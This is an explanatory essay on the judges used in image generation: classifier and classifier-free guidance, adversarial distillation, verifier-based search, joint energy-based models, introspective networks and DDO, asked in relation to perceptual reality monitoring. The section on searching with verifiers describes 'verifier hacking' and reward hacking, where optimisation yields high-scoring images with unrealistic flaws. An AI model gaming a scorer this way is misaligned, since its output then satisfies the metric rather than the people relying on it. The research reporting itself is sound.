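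Dhariwal and Nichol had reported that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples, but *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that training the classifier on images altered to mislead it still improved guidance. This training forces the classifier's gradient to follow features that people can see. Guidance from the robust classifier gave a better FID than guidance from an ordinary one, and human raters clearly preferred its images when comparing pairs made from the same label and random seed.

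Whether the classifier was trained on noisy images also matters. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) examines classifiers trained only on clean images. One way to use them is to give them the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy image. The paper studies how this affects the gradients and proposes ways to stabilise them.

### Guidance without a separate judge

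Ho and Salimans removed the classifier altogether. They train a single diffusion model with labels but hide the label in a random share of the examples, so that the network learns to predict noise both with and without one. At each sampling step they run it twice and combine the predictions:

guided prediction = prediction with label + w × (prediction with label − prediction without label).

The difference in brackets equals the slope that a classifier would supply. By Bayes' rule, p(dog|x) is proportional to p(x|dog)/p(x), so the slope of log p(dog|x) is the score function for dogs minus the score function for all images. In the example with dogs and cats, this is (1 − x) − (−x + tanh x) = 1 − tanh x, the same slope that the separate classifier supplied.

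With real networks the match is only approximate. A network's two predictions need not be consistent with any single probability, so their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans treat this as an advantage, because it means the sampler can't be making a gradient attack on a classifier. Their method still traded FID against Inception Score. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, a weight of 0.3 gave the best FID, 2.43, compared with 2.97 for classifier guidance. Raising the weight to 4 increased the Inception Score from 158 to 421 but worsened the FID to 21.53. Guidance can therefore improve these measures without fooling a classifier, but this doesn't rule out that classifier guidance did fool one.

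Comparing 2.43 with 2.97 overstates the new method's advantage, because the method runs the large network twice per step. With half as many steps, and so about the same computation, its FID was 3.04, slightly worse than the classifier's 2.97. Its practical advantage is simplicity, since it needs one extra line of code in training and no second network. Hiding the label in 10 or 20 per cent of the examples worked equally well, and hiding it in half of them worked worse.

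The method has generally given better images than classifier guidance. Lu suggests this is because a classifier can rely on a few telling features, such as a dog's ears, while a model of dog images has to assign a high probability to the whole picture.

Later variants replace the prediction without a label with another deliberately weakened prediction, such as one from a network with disturbed internal connections. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) expresses this family of methods in one formula and notes that they all need two passes per step, which limits their use in models built to run in a few steps.

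*Guidance for Prior Change via Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) applies the idea behind discriminator guidance outside image generation. Its diffusion model estimates unknown quantities from observations, and guidance lets the user change the model's prior assumptions without retraining it. A second network learns the logarithm of a density ratio, and the sampler adds the gradient of that logarithm to the score function at each of 25 steps.

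### Discriminators that work only in training

Most discriminators in current image generation again serve only to train a generator, as they did in GANs. Running a diffusion model for many steps is slow, so developers use distillation to train a student model that does in a few steps what its teacher does in many. In adversarial distillation, a discriminator compares the student's images with real ones or with the teacher's, and the student learns to produce images that the discriminator can't tell apart from them. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) surveys a range of such methods for images and video, including one that turns a video model into a one-step generator.

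A common design, according to *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), is to freeze a copy of the diffusion model and train small discriminator networks on its features, so the judge is largely a copy of the generator. That paper reduces an eight-step model to two steps and uses the eight-step model's images as its "real" examples. *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) trains a discriminator to separate a model's own videos made in n steps from those made in n + 1. In both cases, "real" means only "made by the slower process", so the label is even further removed from anything caused by the outside world.

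*AdvDMD* (2026) uses the discriminator as a reward model, so the student model gets a higher reward for images that the discriminator scores as real. The discriminator trains on both half-finished and finished images, much as in Kim and colleagues' method. The resulting version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored better in four steps than the original did in 40 on a benchmark for following prompts. The discriminator keeps learning alongside the student, which makes its weaknesses harder to exploit than those of a judge whose weights are frozen at inference time.

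Discriminators can also help set the strength of guidance. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) trains a small network to choose the guidance weight at each step, using a discriminator that compares guided samples with correctly noised ones. After training, sampling uses the small network but not the discriminator.

### Searching with verifiers

Judges that run at inference time are now mostly used to choose between candidates. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that extra denoising steps stop helping after a few dozen. But some starting noises lead to better images than others, so additional computation can be used to search for a good one. They use a verifier, a network that scores candidates, to select which to keep.

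Researchers have tried three ways to search for noise that leads to better images. Random search generates many images and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. Local search starts from one noise sample, tries others close to it, and moves to the best of them. The third method works on partly denoised images, adding different noise to each and continuing from the most promising results. Verifiers rarely work well on noisy images, so in this third method they score the diffusion model's prediction of the finished image instead.

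The researchers tested FLUX.1-dev, a leading text-to-image model at the time, on 200 prompts. Generating an image ordinarily took 30 network evaluations, and the search had a budget of 2,880, enough for 96 images. The table shows random search with different verifiers. The aesthetic score predicts how people would rate an image's looks, CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the text, and ImageReward predicts people's overall preferences. The last column shows the grade from a language model that was not used in the search.

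| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Independent grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each verifier predictably does best on its own measure, so the last column is the most trustworthy. It shows a real but modest gain from nearly a hundred times the computing. Search can also make up for a smaller model. PixArt-Σ with search received a grade of 85.62 with about a tenth of the computing that FLUX used without it.

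Searching for images with a higher aesthetic score slightly weakened their match with the prompt, and searching for a better match slightly reduced their aesthetic quality. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". On ImageNet, choosing the images that a classifier scored highest also reduced variety, because a classifier scores each image separately and doesn't measure how similar the images are to each other. These losses stay limited because every candidate still comes from the diffusion model.

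Following a verifier's gradient removes that limit. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) shows how climbing a reward model's gradient adds fine, unnatural noise patterns to an image while its reward keeps rising. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that even samples found by selection could serve as adversarial examples against the verifier. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same failure when reward models guide training, with every type of reward it tested leading to images with unrealistic flaws and high scores. To counter this, it adds a reward that penalises such flaws, which suggests that reward models for beauty and relevance need to be paired with one for realism.

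Some recent verifiers return more than a number. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026) checks scientific illustrations and returns a verdict, an explanation and instructions for correction. The system generates a new image if the instructions list three or more corrections, and edits the existing one if the problems are few and local. Up to ten rounds of this process raised the average score from 58.7 to 63.5. In *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro picks the most faithful of ten images, but only for one spatial reasoning task. On the other tasks, the ten images were too similar for the choice to matter.

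A verifier can take nearly as long to run as the generator. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), generating an image took 800 milliseconds. CLIPScore took 14 milliseconds to score it, but a verifier built on a large language model took nearly as long as the generation. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation that verification needs. Normally the system turns the generator's output into pixels, and the verifier then encodes the pixels again. Their verifier instead passes the activity of one of the generator's intermediate layers through a small adapter to a compact language model, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. The generator doesn't have to run its remaining layers for candidates that the verifier rejects.

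Generating and checking the first candidate took 102 milliseconds instead of 277, a saving of 63 per cent. The system could therefore examine more candidates in the same total time, and its results on a prompt-following benchmark improved by up to 3.1 per cent. The language model is asked whether the image matches the prompt. The verifier learned to answer this question from 118,000 images, all generated, so its training did not involve comparing real images with generated ones.

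## Can one network both generate images and judge them?

Most of the designs so far pair a generator with a separate judge, but a joint energy-based model (JEM) uses one ordinary image classifier for both jobs. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues pointed out in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) that a classifier's outputs can also define a probability for every image. Adjusting an image to raise this probability lets the classifier generate images.

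### Two readings of the same outputs

A classifier with K categories takes in an image x and outputs K numbers, the logits f_1(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into class probabilities:

p(y|x) = e^(f_y(x)) / Σ_k e^(f_k(x)).

An ordinary classifier uses the sum in the denominator only to make the probabilities add up to 1. A JEM gives the sum a meaning of its own. It defines the joint probability of an image and a class as p(x, y) = e^(f_y(x))/Z, where Z is an unknown constant that is the same for every image. Adding this up over the classes gives the probability of the image alone, so its energy is

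E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k(x)).

The logarithm on the right is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Suppose the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The class probabilities are therefore 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the log-sum-exp is 2.41. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but raises the log-sum-exp to 5.41, which makes the image about 20 times (e³) as probable. Ordinary training leaves this overall level unconstrained because it doesn't affect the classification, so JEM can train it to represent how probable the image is.

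To generate an image, the sampler starts from random noise and runs Langevin dynamics on the pixels, using the slope of the log-sum-exp. This slope is the average of the logits' slopes, weighted by the class probabilities. To generate a particular class, the sampler can follow that class's logit alone, which equals the log-sum-exp plus the logarithm of the class probability (in the example, 2 = 2.41 − 0.41). The slopes of these two terms come from the same network here, but from separate networks in classifier guidance.

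### Training against its own samples

The training objective also splits in two, because log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is ordinary classification. The second involves Z, which nobody can compute, but its slope with respect to the network's weights does not require Z:

slope of log p(x) = (average slope of E over the network's own samples) − (slope of E at x).

The network therefore needs its own samples in order to learn. Each update has five steps.

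1. Take a batch of labelled training images and compute the classification loss.
2. Take a batch from a store of 10,000 earlier samples, replacing about 5 per cent of them with fresh noise.
3. Move these samples 20 Langevin steps down the current energy.
4. Adjust the weights to classify the training images better, lower their energy and raise the energy of the generated samples.
5. Put the generated samples back in the store.

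The network acts as its own critic. Step 4 widens the gap between its scores for real and generated images, much as training does for the discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN. But a JEM has no separate generator to train, because it produces samples by following the slope of its own energy. Since the same network judges and generates the images, the judge can't be discarded after training.

### No output for "real"

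After training, the network outputs only logits, from which users can calculate class probabilities and an energy. Training lowered the energy of real images and raised the energy of generated ones, but the network has no output that represents whether an image is real or generated.

The energy doesn't show whether an image is real or generated either. Suppose a JEM learns the earlier distribution of images A, B and C perfectly. Their energies are then 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609, plus a shared constant. A GAN's discriminator would output 1/2 for all three at this point, whereas the energy still shows that A is more common than C. But a copy of A from the training data has the same energy as a copy of A from the sampler.

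Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, describe the training of an energy-based model as complete when its energies no longer reliably separate real samples from generated ones. Successful training therefore removes the difference needed to judge whether an image is real or generated. In practice, training stops short of this, so some difference may remain, but the design has no output that measures it. Because the normalizing constant Z is unknown, an energy of −2.41 also means little without comparing it to the energies of other images.

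### How well the first JEM worked

On CIFAR-10, the JEM classified 92.9 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 95.8 per cent for a standard classifier of the same type. Most of the difference came from removing batch normalisation, a standard training aid, which by itself lowered the classifier's accuracy to 93.6 per cent. Among earlier models that could both classify and generate images, Glow reached 67.6 per cent and an energy-based model reached 49.1 per cent.

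The JEM's images had an FID of 38.4, against about 25 for the best dedicated generators in the comparison. Its Inception Score of 8.76 was close to theirs, but Grathwohl and colleagues calculated it from only the 10% of samples with the highest class probabilities, pooled from several late stages of training. Without this selection, the score was about 7.8. The selection in effect used the network to filter its own output with a hard cut-off, which favours images that are easy to classify.

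The clearest benefit was better calibration. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 categories, the ordinary classifier was right 74.2 per cent of the time but far too confident. The JEM was right 72.2 per cent of the time, and its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly.

The JEM was also harder to fool. The researchers started from noise and changed the pixels until a classifier labelled the image a car with more than 90 per cent confidence. The ordinary classifier reached that level on shapeless noise, while the images that reached it with the JEM had recognisable features of cars.

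The energy can also be used to repair images the network did not generate. If an attacker has altered a photograph so that the network misclassifies it, a few sampling steps may move it to a more probable image nearby, which the network then classifies. Ten steps protected the JEM better than one, and one better than none. For many sizes of attack, however, it remained less robust than classifiers trained specifically to resist attacks. The tests took a lot of computation and covered only 300 images.

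### Instability and later repairs

Grathwohl and colleagues report that JEM training regularly diverged. The energies of real and generated images have to stay in roughly the same range, and sometimes a stored sample had such an extreme energy that it ruined the weights. When training diverged, the researchers restarted from a saved copy with a different random seed or, late in training, doubled the number of sampling steps. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a whole update of an ordinary classifier.

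Their sampler also only loosely followed Langevin dynamics. With the step size they used, the noise should have had a standard deviation of 1.41, but they set it to 0.01 because the correct amount would have overwhelmed the slope. Samples therefore mostly moved towards higher probability, and the result depended on how many steps they had taken. On CIFAR-10, samples that had taken few steps were almost always frogs, and those that had taken many were almost always cars.

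*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) introduced SADA-JEM, which changes how the network is trained. It adjusts the weights using the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training away from solutions that a small change in the weights would spoil. It also stops using cropped and padded photographs for the generative part of training, because the network had learned to reproduce the crops and padding.

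| Model, on CIFAR-10 | Sampling steps per update | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 20 | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| JEM++, an intermediate version | 10 | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++ without cropping and padding | 10 | 93.6% | 12.9 |
| SADA-JEM | 10 | 96.0% | 11.4 |
| SADA-JEM | 5 | 95.5% | 9.41 |
| Ordinary classifier | – | 96.2% | – |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, a strong GAN | – | – | 2.92 |

The third row shows that nearly all the improvement in image quality came from removing the altered photographs. The new way of adjusting the weights mainly improved accuracy and stability. Calibration improved too. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.5 per cent for the ordinary classifier, 4.2 per cent for the JEM and 2.0 per cent for SADA-JEM.

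More sampling steps made SADA-JEM's images worse, and with 20 steps the FID was 13.1. A proper sampler gets closer to its target the longer it runs, but Yang and colleagues list a noise setting of zero, which makes their method gradient ascent from random starting points rather than sampling. Larger images also need more steps, which kept the method from scaling to ImageNet.

Later work has focused on the same weaknesses. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) adds training on deliberately altered images to both JEM++ and SADA-JEM. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) tests another sampler on the original JEM. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), some successors keep the sampling loop but reduce its computation, while others replace it with an adversarially trained generator, which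 brings back the second network. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) still describes JEMs as weaker generators than dedicated models.

Another option is to combine a JEM with diffusion. *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) describes EGC, a classifier that also receives the noise level, so that the slope of its log-sum-exp can serve as the diffusion model's score function. EGC generates much better images with the U-shaped network common in diffusion models than with a conventional classifier network.

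### Scaling up with CLIP

Ganz and Elad extended the idea from a fixed list of classes to free text. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors, with similar vectors for matching pairs. The energy of an image and a caption is minus the similarity of their vectors. Training lowers the energy of real images with their own captions, and raises it for mismatched pairs and for images the model generated from the caption. A second loss makes the model resistant to small adversarial changes.

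To generate an image, an optimiser starts from noise and adjusts the pixels for 50 steps to increase the image's similarity to the caption. The largest version reached an FID of 23.4 on a standard set of captioned photographs, which beat DALL-E (27.5), a much larger model from 2021, but not GigaGAN (9.1). A medium-sized version reached 26.7. A model of the same size with only the adversarial loss reached 82.0, or 47.6 with a technique that scores many altered views of each image.

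Training on its own failures also made CLIP a better judge. Ganz and Elad made tiny adversarial changes to successfully edited photographs to lower their scores, and to pure noise to raise its scores. Ordinary CLIP then scored the noise higher than the photographs (0.30 to 0.21), while the retrained model still scored the photographs higher (0.20 to 0.10). The retrained model's score reflects both realism and the match with the caption, so a low score doesn't show which is lacking.

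### When unfamiliar images seem more probable

An energy measures how improbable an image is under a model, but for many generative models it is a poor test of whether the image resembles the training data. Grathwohl and colleagues cite the 2018 finding of Nalisnick and colleagues that such models can give unfamiliar images a higher probability density than familiar ones.

The table shows how well several scores separate CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar kinds of images. Each number is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 photograph scores higher than a random unfamiliar image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

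| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | Blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| SADA-JEM (20 steps), density | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | – |
| Ordinary classifier, log-sum-exp | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 | – |
| Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
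| JEM, steepness of density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Glow was trained only on CIFAR-10, but it rated an image of a house number as more probable than a CIFAR-10 photograph about 95% of the time. It rated every blank image as more probable than every photograph.

This can happen because the most probable single image need not look like a typical one. Suppose an "image" consists of 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where every number is 0, at about e^1536 times the density of a typical sample. But typical samples lie at a distance of about 55 from that point, and practically none come near it, because the volume of space around that distance is large enough to outweigh the higher density at the centre.

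Grathwohl and colleagues therefore proposed scoring images by how steeply the density changes around them. They expected an image on a narrow peak, with improbable neighbours, to have a steep slope. For the JEM, this score worked better than density on all four kinds of unfamiliar image. But it can also fail, as in the bell-curve example, where the slope is zero at the peak and steeper at typical points. The older energy-based model had this problem with blank images, where its steepness score was 0.00.

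Generative training doesn't always make the energy a better test of familiarity. The fourth row uses the log-sum-exp from a classifier with no generative training, and it beats the original JEM in all three comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cropped and padded photographs made the JEM spread its probability too widely. SADA-JEM's much better results fit that explanation.

Low energy does not indicate quality, even among a JEM's own samples. The CIFAR-10 model's 100 most probable (lowest-energy) samples were all cars. Within each class, the most probable images had white backgrounds and centred objects, while less probable ones had colourful backgrounds such as forests.

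### Networks that classify their own samples

An older family of designs trains a single network to tell real images from generated ones. In *Introspective Generative Modeling*, Lazarow, Jin and Tu (2017) start with random noise as the negative examples and real images as the positive ones. They train a classifier to separate the two, then change the noise images until the classifier classifies them as real. They add these images to the negative examples and repeat the cycle.

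The method relies on the same ratio as a GAN's discriminator. In each round, multiplying the current distribution by the classifier's odds should give the data distribution. Suppose the starting distribution makes the three images, A, B and C, equally common. The optimal classifier's odds are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and multiplying each by one third gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the data. In the next round, the odds would all be 1. In practice, classifiers are imperfect, so Lazarow and colleagues used 60 to 200 of them in sequence, each improving on the samples from the last. A version with only one classifier produced worse images.

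The system also uses its classifiers at inference time. To make a new texture, it starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the first classifier classifies the image as more likely real than not. It then passes the image to the next classifier, and so on. The paper calls the system's ability to compare its own samples with the training data "introspection", and even "self-awareness". But an image is finished only when it is classified as real, so the classifier's output is useful as a realism score but would be wrong about the source of every finished image.

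In the companion paper *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017) used generated images as difficult negative examples to improve a single classifier's classification. They warn that once the generated images closely resemble real ones, labelling them as negatives may make the classifier worse, so they suggest using held-out data to decide when to stop.

*Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2017) switched to the Wasserstein GAN loss, which made a single network much more capable. On CIFAR-10, the network's Inception Score was 4.62, compared with 1.95 for the earlier single-network version and 3.04 for the earlier sequence of networks. A good Wasserstein GAN of the time scored 7.86.

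They also tested whether a GAN's discriminator could generate images by itself. They trained two networks with the same architecture on celebrity faces, one as a GAN's discriminator and the other introspectively, and then adjusted noise images to raise each network's score. The introspective network produced faces, but the discriminator produced images that did not look like faces, even though it scored them as real. It had been trained only on the flaws in its generator's images, and adjusting images to raise its score produced different flaws. The discriminator shaping that Liu and colleagues used when refining GAN samples corrects the same weakness.

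### A discriminator hidden in two copies of a model

Direct Discriminative Optimization, or DDO, works in the opposite direction from a JEM and finds a judge inside a generator. It applies to generative models that can calculate the probability of a given image, at least approximately, as diffusion models can. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, take a trained model and make two copies. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other, the target, keeps learning. Together they define a discriminator whose logit is

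log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x).

Training uses the ordinary discriminator loss, with dataset images as real and images from the frozen copy as generated. The optimal logit is log(p_data/p_reference), so the loss is lowest when the target's distribution equals the data's. If the reference is the earlier generator of images A, B and C, the discriminator initially scores every image 1/2, because the two copies are identical. At the end of ideal training, the target generates images with exactly the data's distribution, and the discriminator gives the same scores as the earlier generator's optimal discriminator.

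The logarithms for whole images can reach the thousands, where the sigmoid is flat and gives almost no gradient. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the logit by a factor β. By their formula, the optimal target is proportional to p_reference^(1 − 1/β) × p_data^(1/β), which can overshoot the data if β is below 1. With β at 0.5, the target would be 69 per cent A, 25 per cent B and 6 per cent C, although C makes up a fifth of the data.

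The method improved the FID of leading diffusion models, run without guidance, from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.96 to 1.26 on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. It can run in rounds, each taking less than 1 per cent of the original training. After this training, an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece, reached an FID of 1.79 without guidance. Before, it had needed guidance and twice the computation to reach 1.92. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same objective for language models that write text in a few denoising steps.

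DDO uses its judge only during training. Afterwards, the target generates images in the usual way, without the reference, which is an older copy of the model. Someone who kept both copies could still compute the discriminator's output, though for a diffusion model this takes many passes through each network. That output would distinguish real data from the reference's images, so it would not identify images generated by the target.

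### Does the mixture make a network more like human vision?

Vision scientists have long debated whether human vision mainly sorts images into categories or mainly models what the world looks like. Comparing artificial networks rarely settles the debate, because the networks differ in design and training data as well as in training objective. With a JEM, researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the number that sets the balance between classifying images and modeling them during training.

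*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, May 2026) combined classification and generation in each network, varying the generative share α from 0 (pure classification) to 1 (pure generation). The team trained 11 networks for each kind of data and compared them with people on six tests.

| What the test compares with people | Most human-like α |
|---|---|
| Which parts of an image help to identify an object | 0.3 |
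| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| How similar distorted image patches look | 0.6 |
| Which distorted images cause mistakes | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Whether shape or texture decides the answer | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| How answers to ambiguous images are spread | 0.8 |

In all six tests, the best value fell between the two ends of the range. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 9 of the 11 settings lie there. If the best setting were random and independent in each test, all six would fall between the ends about 30 per cent of the time. In four of the tests the best value was around 0.5 to 0.6, which is harder to explain by chance, although three of those four used the same networks, trained on ImageNet.

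The shape-versus-texture test also fits the pattern less neatly than the others. It uses pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin, which people classify by shape about 96 per cent of the time. Chang Ortega and colleagues write that the networks' preference for shape rose steadily with α, and the best mixed networks reached nearly 70 per cent. The purely generative network's answers on this test are unreliable because it had never learned to classify.

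The energy also influenced the networks' answers at inference time. When the researchers ran Langevin steps on one of these conflicting pictures before classifying it, networks with an α of at least 0.3 chose the shape more often, while the purely discriminative network's answers hardly changed. This is probably because texture is often enough to name an object, but a probable image also needs a coherent overall shape.

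The study tests how closely networks resemble human vision. All six tests measure how a network responds to pictures the researchers supply. None requires the network to distinguish those pictures from ones it generated itself, so the study does not test monitoring.

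## What do these judges read, what do they decide, and who acts on the verdict?

PRM's monitor classifies the system's own states, including those the system generates. The table shows how each design does on the five tests for such a monitor.

| Design | Runs during use | Reads the system's own states | Receives states from outside and inside | Judges whether a state reflects the world now | Informs general belief and action |
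|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | No | No | Only in training | No | No |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | No: finished images | Only in training | No: density ratio | No: keeps or discards an image |
| MH-GAN | Yes | No: finished images | One stored photograph per chain | No: density ratio | No: keeps or replaces an image |
| DDLS | Yes | Indirectly: decoded image | Only in training | No: density ratio | No: moves the latent code |
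| Classifier guidance | Yes | Arguably: noisy image | No | No: class | No: shifts the next step |
| Discriminator guidance | Yes | Arguably: noisy image | Only in training | No: density ratio | No: shifts the next step |
| Search with a latent verifier | Yes | Yes: a layer of the generator | No | No: match with the prompt | No: selects a candidate |
| JEM | Yes | Disputed: its own logits | At different times | No: energy | No: changes pixels |
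| Introspective networks | Yes | Arguably: unfinished image | Only in training | No: resemblance to the data | No: changes pixels or stops |
| DDO | No | No | Only in training | No | No |

Eight of the ten designs keep a judge running while they make samples, but none passes the last two tests. Some answers in the middle columns are debatable, and a defender of these designs could argue that the last two tests are too strict.

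### Realism and source are different questions

Comparisons between GANs and the brain tend to merge these two questions. *Modeling Visual Hallucination* (2021) matches the parts of a GAN with parts of the brain, and pairs the discriminator's output "fake or real" with "imagination or real". But if a photograph and a generated image have identical pixels, a discriminator that receives only the pixels has to give both the same score, despite their different origins.

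With a cut-off of 0.5, the optimal discriminator classifies images A and B as real and image C as generated. C makes up 20 per cent of the data, so the discriminator wrongly classifies 20 per cent of data samples as generated. A and B make up half of the generator's output, so it also wrongly classifies 50 per cent of generated samples as real. More training would not reduce these errors, because the discriminator is already optimal.

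The limit depends on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example, that event is "the image is C", and the distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software that flags AI-written text, uses the theorem that a detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) expresses the same limit by stating that the two error rates add up to at least 1 minus the distance. In the example, they are 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7, the minimum possible.

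A different cut-off would not remove the problem. The AUROC, which covers all cut-offs, is the chance that a random real image scores higher than a random generated one, with ties counting as half. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an upper limit on the AUROC of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance. For the three images, this limit is 0.755, but the optimal discriminator reaches only 0.675. Chance is 0.5.

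Deepfake detectors classify images as photographs or as the output of a generator, and their verdict of "real" can depend heavily on the training examples. *SSAFE* (2026) compared several training sets for such a detector, using recent photographs from smartphones and photo websites as part of the test. The detector recognised 29.7 per cent of these photographs as real with one training set and 98.3 per cent with another. Only the examples that defined "real" had changed between the two.

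PRM's question is also about the present. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes Lau's one-sentence version of the theory, which refers to "the external world right now". A discriminator with fixed weights gives yesterday's camera frame the same score as an identical frame from today, so its score doesn't indicate whether a frame is current.

### A successful judge leaves a monitor nothing to find

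After exact rejection sampling, the generated images have the same mixture of A, B and C as the data. The original discriminator still classifies 20 per cent of real images as generated, but it now classifies only 20 per cent of generated images that way. If half its inputs are real and half are generated, it is right half the time. A new discriminator trained on the filtered images could not do better, and its best output would be 1/2 for every image.

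| Samples | A, B and C | Total variation distance from the data | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.30 | 65% |
| Filter with an offset that doubles the odds of acceptance | 41%, 31%, 28% | 0.09 | 54% |
| Exact filter | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0 | 50% |

The last row holds for any judge, however powerful, that looks only at the content of the images. It also holds for the ideal versions of DDLS, discriminator guidance and JEMs, because they all produce the data distribution. The more a judge improves a sampler, the harder it is for a monitor to tell the sampler's images from real ones by content alone.

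Some designs deliberately produce images that don't match the data distribution. Strong classifier guidance makes dogs that are too typical, and a search with a verifier produces images with unusually high verifier scores. A monitor could still detect such images, but a high score from the judge would now suggest that an image was generated. If collaborative sampling refined every generated image until it reached the median score of real photographs, half of the photographs would score below the median but no generated image would, so any image below the median would be real. If real and generated images were equally common, two thirds of the images at or above the median would be generated.

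### How far real samplers fall short

Real samplers don't match the data exactly, so a content monitor would still have something to detect. *AIGI-26* (2026) tests deepfake detectors on images from 26 modern generators, using average precision to measure how well each detector's scores separate generated images from real ones. One detector, MAFDNet, scored between 83.5 and 99.9 per cent, depending on the generator, and at least 95 per cent on 17 of the 26. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 was among the easiest to detect, at 99.9 per cent.

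The same benchmark shows how specialised this ability is. Most of its 15 ready-made detectors performed near chance, and three missed at least 99.8 per cent of the generated images. Training on the new images helped, but often not on a second dataset, where one retrained detector caught 91.6 per cent of generated images but also flagged 86 per cent of real ones as generated. In *REALIS* (2026), the average AUROC was 0.86 on the ordinary test images but only about 0.75 on a harder set, although both sets used the same real images.

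The differences exist, but a sampler's own judge is poorly suited to finding them because the sampler selects or adjusts images until that judge scores them highly. This removes the differences the judge can detect and may leave others. MAFDNet, by contrast, had no part in making the images it classified. In the experiment by Lee, Xu and colleagues with celebrity faces, images adjusted to raise their score from a GAN's discriminator were rated as real but did not look like faces, and another network might have rejected them.

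Small differences are also of little use for classifying single images. According to a bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, the total variation distance between n real samples and n generated ones is at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2), where δ is the distance for a single sample. If δ is 0.3, 67 samples from the same source are enough to identify that source with 95 per cent accuracy, but if δ is 0.03, the same guarantee takes about 6,700. Pooling samples helps someone who wants to know whether a whole batch came from a generator. A monitor has to classify each state while it lasts, and it can't assume that thousands of successive states had the same source.

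### Cues outside the image

The chance result applies only to content, and most of Michel's cues, such as signal strength and voluntary control, are not part of the content. If seeing a red dot produces a firing rate of 16 and imagining it produces 11, a monitor can distinguish them even if their content is identical.

The judges in samplers make little use of such cues. Discriminator guidance comes closest, because its discriminator receives the noise level as an input, and Michel's monitor also needs an estimate of noise. But real and generated images have the same range of noise levels in training, so the noise level by itself doesn't indicate whether an image is real or generated. Control would be a better cue, since a prompt and a random code determine what a sampler produces. A verifier compares the image with the prompt, but a close match raises its score, whereas for a reality monitor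 a close match with one's own intentions is usually evidence that a state is internal.

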